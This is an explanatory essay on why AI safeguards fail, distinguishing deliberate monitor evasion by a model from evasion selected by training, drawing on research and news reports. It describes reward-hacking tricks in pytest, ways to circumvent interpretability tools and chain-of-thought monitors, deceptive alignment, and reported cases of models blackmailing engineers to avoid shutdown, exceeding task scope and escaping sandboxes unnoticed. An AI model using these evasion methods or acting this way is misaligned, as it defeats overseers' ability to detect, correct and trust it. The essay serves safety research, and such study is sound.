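# Two ways AI safeguards fail: deliberate evasion by a model and evasion selected by training

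## How safeguards inspect a model and how training changes it

In AI safety, a safeguard is any check meant to reveal or stop misbehaviour by a model, such as a test before release, a monitor that runs while the model works, or a procedure for shutting it down. Some safeguards examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or the numbers it computes along the way. When one of these fails, it can be hard to tell why. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes a case from OpenAI. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) had to repair a small codebase until it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code does what it should. In its written reasoning, the agent went over a few possible repairs and some functions worth looking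 at. It then edited a test so that the test would pass trivially. A second model, which was checking that reasoning for signs of cheating, did not flag any.

The transcript would look the same whether the agent hid the cheating or training removed the traces. The agent may have had some representation of a reader to avoid and left its plan out for that reason. Or attempts that spelled out the plan may have received less reward during training, so that such passages became rare. In that case, the agent need not represent a monitor at all. OpenAI had made the monitor's verdict part of this agent's reward, so a process that could remove the traces was at work, but that alone does not show that the agent had no representation of the monitor.

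### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, takes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as an example: the model's last step yields 32,000 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole output y after a prompt x:

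π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do. In this field, a "policy" is any rule that gives probabilities to actions in each situation, and a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Because those actions are probabilistic, the question "does this model cheat?" often has no yes-or-no answer. On the same task, a model may repair the code in forty-nine attempts and tamper with a test in the fiftieth, and training can greatly change that proportion.

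The shift comes from the reward, a number that some scoring rule assigns to each output. The model produces outputs, the rule scores them, and an update to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities) makes high-scoring outputs likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. A simple version of the update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in more general form, is

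Δθ ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the weights, R is the reward and b is a baseline, often the average reward of other attempts at the same prompt. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely. The size of the bracket determines how far they move, and its sign determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a hard coding task. Nine fail and get a reward of 0, and the tenth deletes the failing test and gets 1. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.1, the tenth attempt gets a factor of +0.9 and the others get −0.1 each, so the update makes deleting the test more likely. The formula doesn't account for why an attempt passed or which parts of its output were useful. Lambert points out that several common algorithms apply the same factor to every token in an output. If the tenth attempt opened with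 a paragraph of reasoning, that paragraph also becomes more likely, whether or not it helped the attempt pass.

Deleting the test is an instance of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Reward hacking is older than AI. Baker and colleagues recall that when the government of Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail in 1902, people began to farm rats. In coding, reward hacking often exploits technical loopholes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies three of them in pytest, a tool for running tests on Python programs. A submission can end the test program with a success signal before any failure is recorded, return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or add a configuration file that changes failures into passes in the report. Hu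 and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if its code contained one of these tricks, passed the ordinary grader, and failed a stricter grader that called the function directly and compared its answers with the right ones.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that can obtain a reward by retrieving the original fix from a project's history or by reading leaked information about it. The resulting patch passes the tests, and the problem is visible only in the record of how the agent produced it.

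Reward hacking also occurs outside coding. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat task in which a model learned to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and a biography task in which it learned to add invented facts because more detail raised the score. They also mention reward hacking as one proposed explanation for a recent incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark.

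### What a safeguard can look at

The most direct safeguard checks a model's answers, its code and the commands it runs. The checker can be a person, a program or another language model. Wong and colleagues used a large model as a judge, gave it a description of the task and a general account of reward hacking, and had it score each finished output from 0 to 10. They did not tell it about the specific loophole, because a developer would usually not know of it in advance. This kind of check needs no access to the model's internal workings, but it can detect only problems that show in the output.

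One form of internal inspection is reading the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the design of current models should make this text informative. For each token, computation passes through a fixed stack of layers from first to last. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text, which serves as scratch memory. The text is legible to people by default because models learn from human writing.

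The argument applies to tasks that need long reasoning. On easier tasks, Korbak and colleagues say, a model may think out loud merely because it tends to, and that tendency could go away. Making a unit test pass trivially is easy, so the agent at OpenAI could probably have done it without writing the plan down. Even on hard tasks, some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not necessarily the incriminating part.

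Another reason to read the chain of thought is that it may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the reward depends on the final answer and nobody grades the reasoning, so training changes the reasoning only through its contribution to answers that score well. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought in this respect to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token.

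Activations are the other target of internal inspection. People cannot read these numbers directly, so researchers train an activation probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and scores a property such as deception. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built probes for a coding agent that could edit its own tests. One probe scores each token the agent writes with a weighted sum of the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The weights come from about 133,000 labelled attempts at coding problems. Since the agent computes its activations anyway, the probe needs no second run of the model and can give a score before the agent finishes writing.

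A probe's accuracy depends on its training examples, and mistakes in choosing them can be easy to overlook. When Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on cheating that had succeeded, the monitors were poor at recognizing attempts to cheat in general, and some tended to give such attempts lower cheating scores than honest work on the same problem. Labelling every attempt as cheating, whether or not it succeeded, largely fixed the problem.

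Developers combine these methods. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI runs activation probes first, then reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, and then investigative agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

A third kind of safeguard tests whether a model accepts correction and shutdown. The tester puts the model in a situation where someone is about to switch it off, replace it or change its goals, and records whether it resists. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which models from across the industry blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. The scenarios were fictional, as they nearly always have to be, and this limits what such tests can establish. Korbak and colleagues note that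 models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated, and that this can affect their behaviour. Internal inspection is attractive partly for this reason, since it might still work after models had learned to give reassuring answers.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of innocent outputs that it flags.

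In a hypothetical set of 1,000 coding attempts, 100 involve cheating and 900 are honest. A monitor flags 80 of the cheating attempts and 45 of the honest ones, so its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Of its 125 flags, 45 are wrong, a little over a third. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts involved cheating, the monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 8 of them and flag about 50 honest attempts, so roughly six in seven flags would be wrong.

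Most monitors give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more cheating but also flags more honest work. Wong and colleagues set their probes to a false-alarm rate of 5% for most experiments and also tried 1% and 10%. The acceptable rate depends on what happens after a flag. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent's session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because a false alarm there only interrupts the work, the monitor can be fairly sensitive.

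Baker and colleagues measured how much a monitor's recall improves when it can read a model's reasoning. During training, an advanced OpenAI model had discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task: ending the test run early, and raising a signal that made the test software skip its tests. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs flagged 60% of these cases, and the same monitor flagged 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can tell from the available signals whether a model is misbehaving.

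The 95% recall figure includes only hacks that someone has noticed. Computing recall requires identifying the misbehaviour independently of the monitor, which Baker and colleagues could do because a simple text search finds both tricks once someone knows what to look for. They found few hacks that the monitor had missed, but they did not search systematically.

### Watching a model and training it on the verdict

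A developer can use a monitor only to observe. The monitor's verdict goes to a person or blocks an output, but the model's weights stay the same, so the verdict alone doesn't make the model more or less likely to do anything. Business Today reports that, in September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

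Alternatively, the developer can include the monitor's verdict in the reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty for each flagged output, so that a flag directly discourages cheating. Wong and colleagues work out the incentives for an idealized monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random. In their coding task, passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns half a point. Without a monitor, a successful cheat scores 3.5. With a monitor that deducts 3 points for each flag, the cheat scores 3.5 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and averages about 1.25 after deductions for false alarms, so it now earns more than cheating on average.

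That sum depends on the errors being random, but a real monitor's misses tend to have something in common. Suppose it rarely flags cheating that comes with a calm explanation of the code. Such cheating then earns close to 3.5 each time, and if the model ever produces it, the update makes it more likely. This can happen without the model representing the monitor, just as the model could become more likely to delete tests without a theory of the grader. The honest solution also earns full reward, so evasion is not inevitable. According to Baker and colleagues, the balance depends on which behaviour is easier to learn and earns more. The cumulative push of training towards whatever earns reward is called optimization pressure, and including a monitor in the reward exposes the monitor's blind spots to that pressure.

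Wong and colleagues also tried an intermediate use, screening, in which the developer drops flagged outputs from training without penalizing them. The model then learns only from outputs the monitor let through. Even using a monitor only for observation can affect training. Baker and colleagues used their monitor's flags to find and repair faulty tasks, but they point out that this closes only the loopholes the monitor can find, so hacks with nothing suspicious in the reasoning keep earning reward. They call the effect very slight and had found no evidence of it in practice.

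When a monitor finds nothing while a model misbehaves, did the model conceal its behaviour, or did training favour behaviour that the monitor misses? Can training defeat internal inspection before any model can deliberately deceive its overseers?

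## Deliberate evasion, selected evasion and incidental loss of visibility

Some monitors miss misbehaviour because they were ineffective from the start. A monitor that could have worked may also fail because of what the model does or how training changed it, and this can happen in three main ways.

Evasion is deliberate when a model represents the monitor and acts in order to avoid detection. Suppose a coding agent infers from a configuration file that someone reads its reasoning whenever it edits a test. It decides to tamper with a test anyway, works out that a written plan would give it away, and leaves the plan out of its reasoning. Representing the monitor isn't enough to make this omission deliberate, since most language models have learned about monitoring from their training text and can describe it when asked. The model must also leave the plan out in order to avoid detection.

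Selected evasion exists because training rewarded behaviour that the monitor missed, whether or not the model represents the monitor. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) describes a likely example. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained models with lie detectors, using a dataset of 65,000 synthetic conversations. Accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but with poor detectors more than 80% of responses became deceptive, presumably because the lies that the detector missed still earned reward. This result does not show whether any of the models represented the detector.

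Incidental loss of visibility is a fall in monitorability that training causes as a side effect, without rewarding evasion. If a developer rewards brevity to save computing costs, the model's reasoning may get shorter, and a sentence about tampering with a test may disappear along with many harmless ones. This would happen even if nobody had built a monitor. Selected evasion, by contrast, depends on the particular monitor, because one with different blind spots would have led training to reinforce different behaviour.

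Evasion can be both deliberate and selected, because "deliberate" describes what the model is doing now and "selected" describes why training made it behave that way.

### Sharkey's passive and active methods

*Circumventing interpretability* (Sharkey, 2022) drew the line differently in an earlier classification of how a capable AI might defeat interpretability methods, which translate a model's internal representations into terms that people can understand. The shortest definitions are in the original version (Conjecture, 2022), published a few months earlier by the AI safety company where Sharkey then worked. Passive circumvention happens during normal learning, without the AI intending to become harder to interpret, while active circumvention is intentional.

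Sharkey's example of the passive kind is polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image-recognition network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which of these the network has detected. Training did not reward this ambiguity. But Sharkey also classes as passive what may happen when developers put an interpretability tool into the loss function, the score that training tries to lower. The loss then rises whenever the tool finds an unsafe representation, so training may favour unsafe representations that the tool can't detect. "Passive" therefore covers both incidental loss of visibility and selected evasion. These need different remedies, because taking the tool out of the loss function would remove the pressure to evade it but would not reduce polysemanticity.

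Sharkey lists 22 methods of circumvention. Eleven can be passive or active. For instance, a model might, with or without intent, encode a dangerous thought in activations so small that a tool treats them as noise. The other eleven are "strictly active", such as deleting a dangerous representation before an inspection and relearning it afterwards.

Sharkey thought that strictly active methods generally need advanced capabilities, because many of them rely on gradient hacking, in which a model steers its own training by choosing outputs whose scores will change its weights in the way it wants. The model would need at least a rough picture of its own weights and of how changing them would change its thinking. It would also need to know which outputs produce the errors that lead to those changes, and to make the changes without losing the ability to keep making them. It would have to plan all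 this where its overseers couldn't see. Sharkey considered this possible but expected that an AI with such abilities would have better ways to escape, and so was more concerned about passive methods.

This argument applies to gradient hacking and similarly difficult kinds of evasion, but some deliberate evasion is much simpler. Sharkey also describes an AI that leaves messages for its later self in filenames or a web search history, and thinks this would be easy unless someone watched the AI constantly. Leaving a plan out of a chain of thought is probably also easier to attempt than gradient hacking, although solving a hard task without writing the plan down may not be. So the argument is a reason to expect selected evasion before the most elaborate kinds of deliberate evasion, but not before every kind.

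### How a behaviour arose and how it works

Sharkey wrote that active methods work only if nobody can see, or is looking at, the thoughts behind them, and also that some methods can only be active. Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, objected that no single meaning of "active" makes both statements true. If it means "through the agent's actions", then an active method could work even when the thoughts behind it are visible, because training against a tool might produce actions that hide misbehaviour as a side effect, with no thought of hiding. If it means "deliberately", then no method has to be active, since training could in principle produce any of them without deliberation. Collman proposed asking separately how the behaviour came to be selected and how the model carries it out.

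Sharkey replied that "deliberately" was the intended meaning and that the distinction made sense. But Sharkey thought that the strictly active strategies, even if training had selected them, would be extremely unlikely to succeed without coherent internal representations to help coordinate them. Collman agreed that something inside the model must lead to the right actions, but not that it has to be there for that purpose. A set of innocent habits could be enough if they happened to help the strategy and occur at the right times. Collman thought this was a serious concern mainly when developers train against their tools. Collman had no estimate of the probability but wanted a real argument before dismissing it.

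Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | The model aims to avoid the monitor | The model has no such aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Training rewarded the evasion** | Selected and deliberate: attempts that involved planning around the reviewer earned more, so the model now plans around reviewers | Selected only: reports that happened to reassure the reviewer earned more, so the model now writes such reports |
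| **Training did not reward the evasion** | Deliberate only: the model infers from a file that someone reads its reasoning, and leaves its plan out | Incidental loss of visibility: training for brevity shortened the reasoning, and the plan disappeared with the rest |

Another reader of Sharkey's post argued that a model must become deceitful before it can hide, but this is true only of deliberate evasion.

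The top right cell is the difficult one. It includes simple cases, such as a suspicious phrase that has become rare because it attracted penalties. It may also include behaviour that manipulates an inspector, which Sharkey had classed as strictly active. For example, a coding agent might write a report on each task for a reviewer whose approval counts towards the reward. The agent tends to write long reports on difficult tasks, because there is more to describe, and it also cheats most often on those tasks. Busy reviewers tend to approve long reports, so cheating with a long report earns more reward than cheating with a short one. Training therefore reinforces long reports where they conceal the most. The thought behind each report might simply be "this was complicated, so I should be thorough", and an inspector with perfect access to that thought would find nothing wrong with it.

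A training update can only reinforce what the model actually produces, which limits how elaborate such behaviour is likely to become. If each step of a strategy appears by chance in one attempt out of ten, independently of the others, a six-step strategy appears in one attempt in a million. Deleting a representation before every inspection and relearning it afterwards takes several steps that are useless on their own, so Sharkey's doubts about that strategy seem well founded. Reassuring a reviewer may take only one step, and Collman singled out manipulation of the interpreter as something that seemed quite plausible under the right selection pressure. Longer strategies could also build up gradually if each step earned a little extra reward, but neither Sharkey nor Collman offered evidence on how many strategies meet that condition.

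### Deception without intent

Evolution has produced many cases of this kind. Sharkey used some of them to classify methods of circumvention: some animals stay where predators don't look, some blend into the background, and the orchid mantis looks like a flower. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, describe female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which copy the mating flashes of another genus to lure its males, then eat them. The firefly surely has no beliefs about what the males believe, but fireflies whose flashes fooled more males presumably ate better and left more offspring.

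Whether the firefly is deceiving the males depends partly on whether deception requires intent. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* requires it: to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers also allow for accidental deception. If someone announces a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener expects to hear about C. S. Lewis, they would say the speaker has deceived the listener. Many others would say the speaker has only misled the listener, since a person can mislead with or without intent.

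Some AI researchers also include intent in their definition of deception. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share. However, the paper defines belief and intention only in terms of behaviour, so a trained system might meet these definitions without containing anything a person would recognise as a plan.

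Functional accounts do without intent. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) divides the definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms into three conditions: one animal conveys misinformation to another, it does so systematically, and it benefits at the other's expense. Skyrms makes the notion of misinformation precise with a measure from information theory, which Artiga and Paternotte set out. The information that a message m carries about a state of the world q is

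I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) )

A message misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that is not actual. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 10% of all its attempts, but in only 2% of those with calm, orderly reasoning. Seeing calm reasoning then lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to 2%, so it carries log₂(0.02/0.10), or about −2.3 bits, of information about cheating. This is helpful when the attempt is honest, but it is misinformation when the agent has cheated.

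Skyrms counts misinformation as deception only if it also benefits the sender, and it isn't clear that reward benefits a language model. Artiga and Paternotte avoid this problem because they don't define deception by benefit or harm, since people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes lies that leave the liar worse off. They propose that a state is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. A thing's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. This definition also separates deception from error. A monkey that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms the others without deceiving them, since alarm calls exist because they have been right often enough.

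Artiga and Paternotte write about organisms, but their account carries over fairly naturally to reinforcement learning, which also preserves behaviour because of its effects. Selected evasion would count as deceptive when it misinforms a monitor, since the monitor's error helps explain why the behaviour exists. Reasoning that became shorter to save computation would not count, because the monitor's errors do not explain why it became shorter.

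*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) revises the account in reply to critics who raised cases such as a butterfly that merely looks like another species. On Skyrms's measure, the butterfly would misinform, because the resemblance raises the probability of the wrong species. The revised account requires a deceptive trait to have the function of producing or maintaining a false representation, by partly copying something else. A trait that only prevents a true representation hides rather than deceives. A camouflaged gecko may deceive a predator that takes the area to be empty, but it only hides from a predator that has no view about whether the area is empty. Likewise, leaving a plan out of a chain of thought hides it from a reader who has formed no opinion, and may deceive one who takes the transcript as a record of honest work. Most monitors return a verdict, so an omission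 will often support a false one.

The functional view has also gained support in work on human deception. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits Artiga and Paternotte's arguments with helping to change its original plan, which was to treat deception as a kind of manipulation.

If "deceive" requires intent, a model that shows no sign of deception could still routinely mislead its monitor. If the word also covers responses that mislead without intent, finding that a model deceives does not establish that it plans to. Cundy's figure for deceptive responses can therefore easily give the wrong impression. It is probably clearest to use "deceive" where there is evidence of intent and "mislead" where there isn't.

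### Telling the cases apart in practice

The simplest test would be to search the model's activations for a plan to hide, but this relies on internal inspection, whose reliability is itself in doubt. Behavioural experiments are an alternative. Like any measurement of recall, they need an independent way to identify misbehaviour. They should also compare how visible the cheating is, since the amount of cheating may change too.

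Researchers can test whether a model hides its plans in response to monitoring by giving it the same tasks, sometimes with evidence that someone reads its reasoning and sometimes with evidence that nobody does. If it writes its plans down only when the evidence suggests nobody is reading, the hiding depends on some cue or belief about monitoring. Artiga and Paternotte cite a similar case in a chimpanzee, Yeroen, who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was around. They note that it can be hard to tell whether deception in primates is intentional.

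A model that responds to signs of an audience may be doing so only out of habit. If every training run with a penalty began with the same notice about logging, that notice alone might trigger the omission. Researchers can reduce this problem by using evidence unlike anything in training, such as an email among the agent's files that mentions that the logging server is down until Tuesday. The email should not affect a habit tied to the notice, but it might change the behavior of a model that reasons about monitors. If the hiding doesn't change at all, researchers can conclude little, because the model may treat the email as a possible test or hide all the time as a precaution.

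Researchers can also test the model with a monitor that wasn't used in training. Suppose training has cut the old monitor's recall from 90% to 30%, but a new monitor with a different design still catches 85% of the cheating. The evasion then looks fitted to the old monitor's blind spots, as selected evasion often would be. If the new monitor fails too, the result is harder to interpret, because two monitors built on similar language models may share blind spots, and selected evasion can carry over from one to the other. The new monitor may, however, catch a deliberate evader simply because the evader has no information that the monitor exists.

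It would therefore help to run the new monitor twice, once in secret and once after describing it to the model. If recall drops only after the description, selection against the old monitor is a poor explanation for the drop by itself. But the description may have changed how the model writes for a reason other than evasion, and a control with an equally long but irrelevant description would not entirely rule this out.

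The most direct test of selection is to repeat the training from the same weights and on the same tasks, but with the monitor's verdict left out of the reward. If the hiding disappears across several runs, pressure from the monitor probably caused it. That pressure could have produced either a habit or a plan, though, so the test doesn't show how the original model hides. If the hiding remains, the pressure wasn't necessary for it. The cause could be a side effect of the other training, a plan that the model forms for itself, or some other reward for evasion that nobody has noticed. The test is also expensive. Sharkey mentions that developers might be reluctant to discard even one model because training takes weeks and costs millions of dollars. A rerun on a small model would cost less, but it may be a poor guide to a large one.

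Sharkey suggests an easier check for developers who insist on training against an interpretability tool. They could also penalize the model for containing a recognizable representation of some harmless fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and regularly give it tasks that require the fact. If the model keeps getting these tasks right while the tool detects nothing, it can evidently use knowledge that the tool misses. Developers could then find a blind spot without waiting for dangerous behaviour. The check would not show that the model uses the same blind spot for anything dangerous, and a simple fact may be easier to conceal than a long plan.

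### Mixed cases

Training can also select for deliberate evasion. Suppose that in a few attempts an agent considers what its reviewer will object to and leaves that out of its report. Those attempts receive more reward, so the training update makes the whole pattern more likely, including the thinking about the reviewer. Rerunning the training without the reviewer would probably remove this evasion, and giving the model new evidence about who is watching would probably change it, so the tests would correctly identify it as both selected and deliberate.

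Whether training favours a model that plans its evasion probably depends on what the monitor can see. If the monitor reads the chain of thought, a model that writes out its plan to fool the monitor is likely to be penalised. Training then favours planning where the monitor can't see it, or hiding without a plan. The variety of monitors may matter too. A few habits may be enough to evade one fixed monitor, but when there are many different monitors, working out what each one looks for could earn more reward than learning a separate habit for each, provided that the model can do it. Using more monitors in training would make shared blind spots rarer, but it might also increase the reward for planning.

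A behaviour can also change from one kind to another during training. An agent may at first leave out its plans because it has reasoned about the reviewer, then keep leaving them out after that reasoning has stopped, because the omission still earns reward. Sharkey's list includes a deliberate version of this, in which an AI does its deceptive thinking in rare moments and otherwise follows the stored conclusions. Developers who inspect only the finished model could then find a harmless-looking habit with no sign of how it began. If they keep copies from different stages of training, they can run the same tests on each, and an early copy may still contain the original reasoning.

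## What deliberate evasion requires and how far models have it

To evade a monitor on purpose, a model needs a goal that detection would interfere with. It must know, or at least guess, that it is being monitored and what the monitor reads. It must be able to work out a course of action that the monitor will miss. It also needs enough control over the monitored signal to carry this out. For example, a model that decides to keep a plan out of its chain of thought must be able to avoid writing it there.

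A model that lacks any one of these can't evade deliberately, so developers could in principle rely on whichever is weakest. In early 2026 the weakest seemed to be models' control over their written reasoning, but by the end of the year that weakness was much harder to rely on.

### A reason to hide

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of why a trained model might have such a reason. The paper uses the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. That objective may differ from the base objective, which is whatever training rewards. The paper calls such a model deceptively aligned if it does what training rewards only because training would otherwise change its objective.

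Their example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. More generally, if the first k of n episodes are training, waiting gives the robot n − k visits to B instead of one, so waiting is better whenever at least two episodes follow training.

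For deceptive alignment to occur, Hubinger and colleagues propose, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It has an objective that extends across parameter updates (changes to its weights).
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for achieving a particular base objective, and it has some model of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does itself.

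Without an objective that outlasts an update, the robot would optimise only for the current episode, so it would go straight to B and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour such objectives. They think training is most likely to do so when its setup calls for them, for example because actions in one episode have permanent consequences in later ones.

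A robot that didn't realise that its behaviour affected later updates would also go straight to B, since it would see nothing to gain by holding back. To hold back, it would need to know about the pressure it is under, but not about its developers or their algorithm. Training could teach this gradually, because each piece of information about the base objective helps the model score a little better. A model could also learn it from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that forecasts technology shares, receives data about current AI to improve its forecasts, and learns about its own situation from that data.

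If the robot expected training to continue forever, it would never gain anything by going to A. It would then either always go to B or never go there. Because a model acts on its expectation, it can be deceptively aligned even if it is wrong about when training ends. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a model could easily learn by trial and error that the threat can disappear. It would have to infer this or start out assigning some probability to training ending.

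The paper distinguishes whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. Seven years later, the condition that a model understands its training process looks much easier to meet, because language models learn from text that includes descriptions of how developers train language models. There is no equally simple reason to expect a model to have objectives that extend across training updates.

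But a model can have a reason to evade a monitor without being deceptively aligned. If a monitor can halt a coding agent's session, an agent whose only goal is to finish the current task has a reason to hide a forbidden shortcut. It doesn't need goals that extend beyond the next update. The conditions matter most for the more dangerous case in which a model behaves well throughout training in order to act differently later.

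Without being told to, models sometimes do things that a monitor should catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would attack targets outside their assigned scope in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed an attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects.

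Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and then exceeded them. It had reason to hide this reasoning but wrote it where a monitor could read it, which is evidence against deliberate evasion of a chain-of-thought monitor in those runs. It exceeded the limits substantially less when the testers said that anything not listed was out of scope, so some of the behaviour may have come from a generous reading of the instructions rather than a willingness to defy them.

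### Knowing about the monitor and planning around it

Models reason about tests and oversight more than they used to, and capability training seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI reported on its alignment research blog that, during some reinforcement learning runs, o3 and newer models came to reason more about how they were rewarded, graded or overseen. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming", and it increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. The increase fits the gradual route that Hubinger and colleagues described, in which knowing more about the reward helps a model earn it.

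Models write that they suspect they are being tested far more often in some settings than in others. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, gives figures from an OpenAI study of six models. In one evaluation, the suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it appeared in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes the researchers examined. Both ranges count only suspicions that the models wrote down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

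A model may correctly guess that a scenario is artificial without knowing how a monitor works or whether anyone reads its reasoning. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with high rates of metagaming that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Their experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the model thinks is being tested. For instance, if a model thinks a blocked folder is a test of ingenuity, it may treat getting past the block as the right answer.

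AISI has measured something closer to the ability to get past a monitor. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes an experiment in which researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but didn't read their reasoning. Of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% succeeded without setting off an alert. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

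The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex operations.

It is hard to say how much of this was planning. A model might choose a route because it expects the monitor to overlook it, or it might take the shortest way out and happen not to trigger an alert. The second explanation would fit with the monitor noticing nearly all the complicated escapes.

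### Controlling the written reasoning

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a study of how well models can control their chains of thought. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a test suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark, with science questions and software repairs among them, with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, or adding a given word to each sentence. CoT controllability is how often a model can change its written reasoning as instructed while still doing the task.

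The researchers tested 13 models, and all did badly. OpenAI gives scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but says most models stayed below 10%. OpenAI may have left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it dates from early 2025 and was no longer current. This is a guess, and Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* casts doubt on it by listing the model among the 13 and still giving the maximum as about 15.4%.

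The models were much better at controlling their final answers, for which The Decoder reports scores between 37.8% and 69.3%. So they could usually understand this sort of instruction and often follow it in their answers, but not in their reasoning. In one case, the researchers told GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It used the word several times, noted this in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. Stronger models also tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, which would make an attempt at concealment easy to spot.

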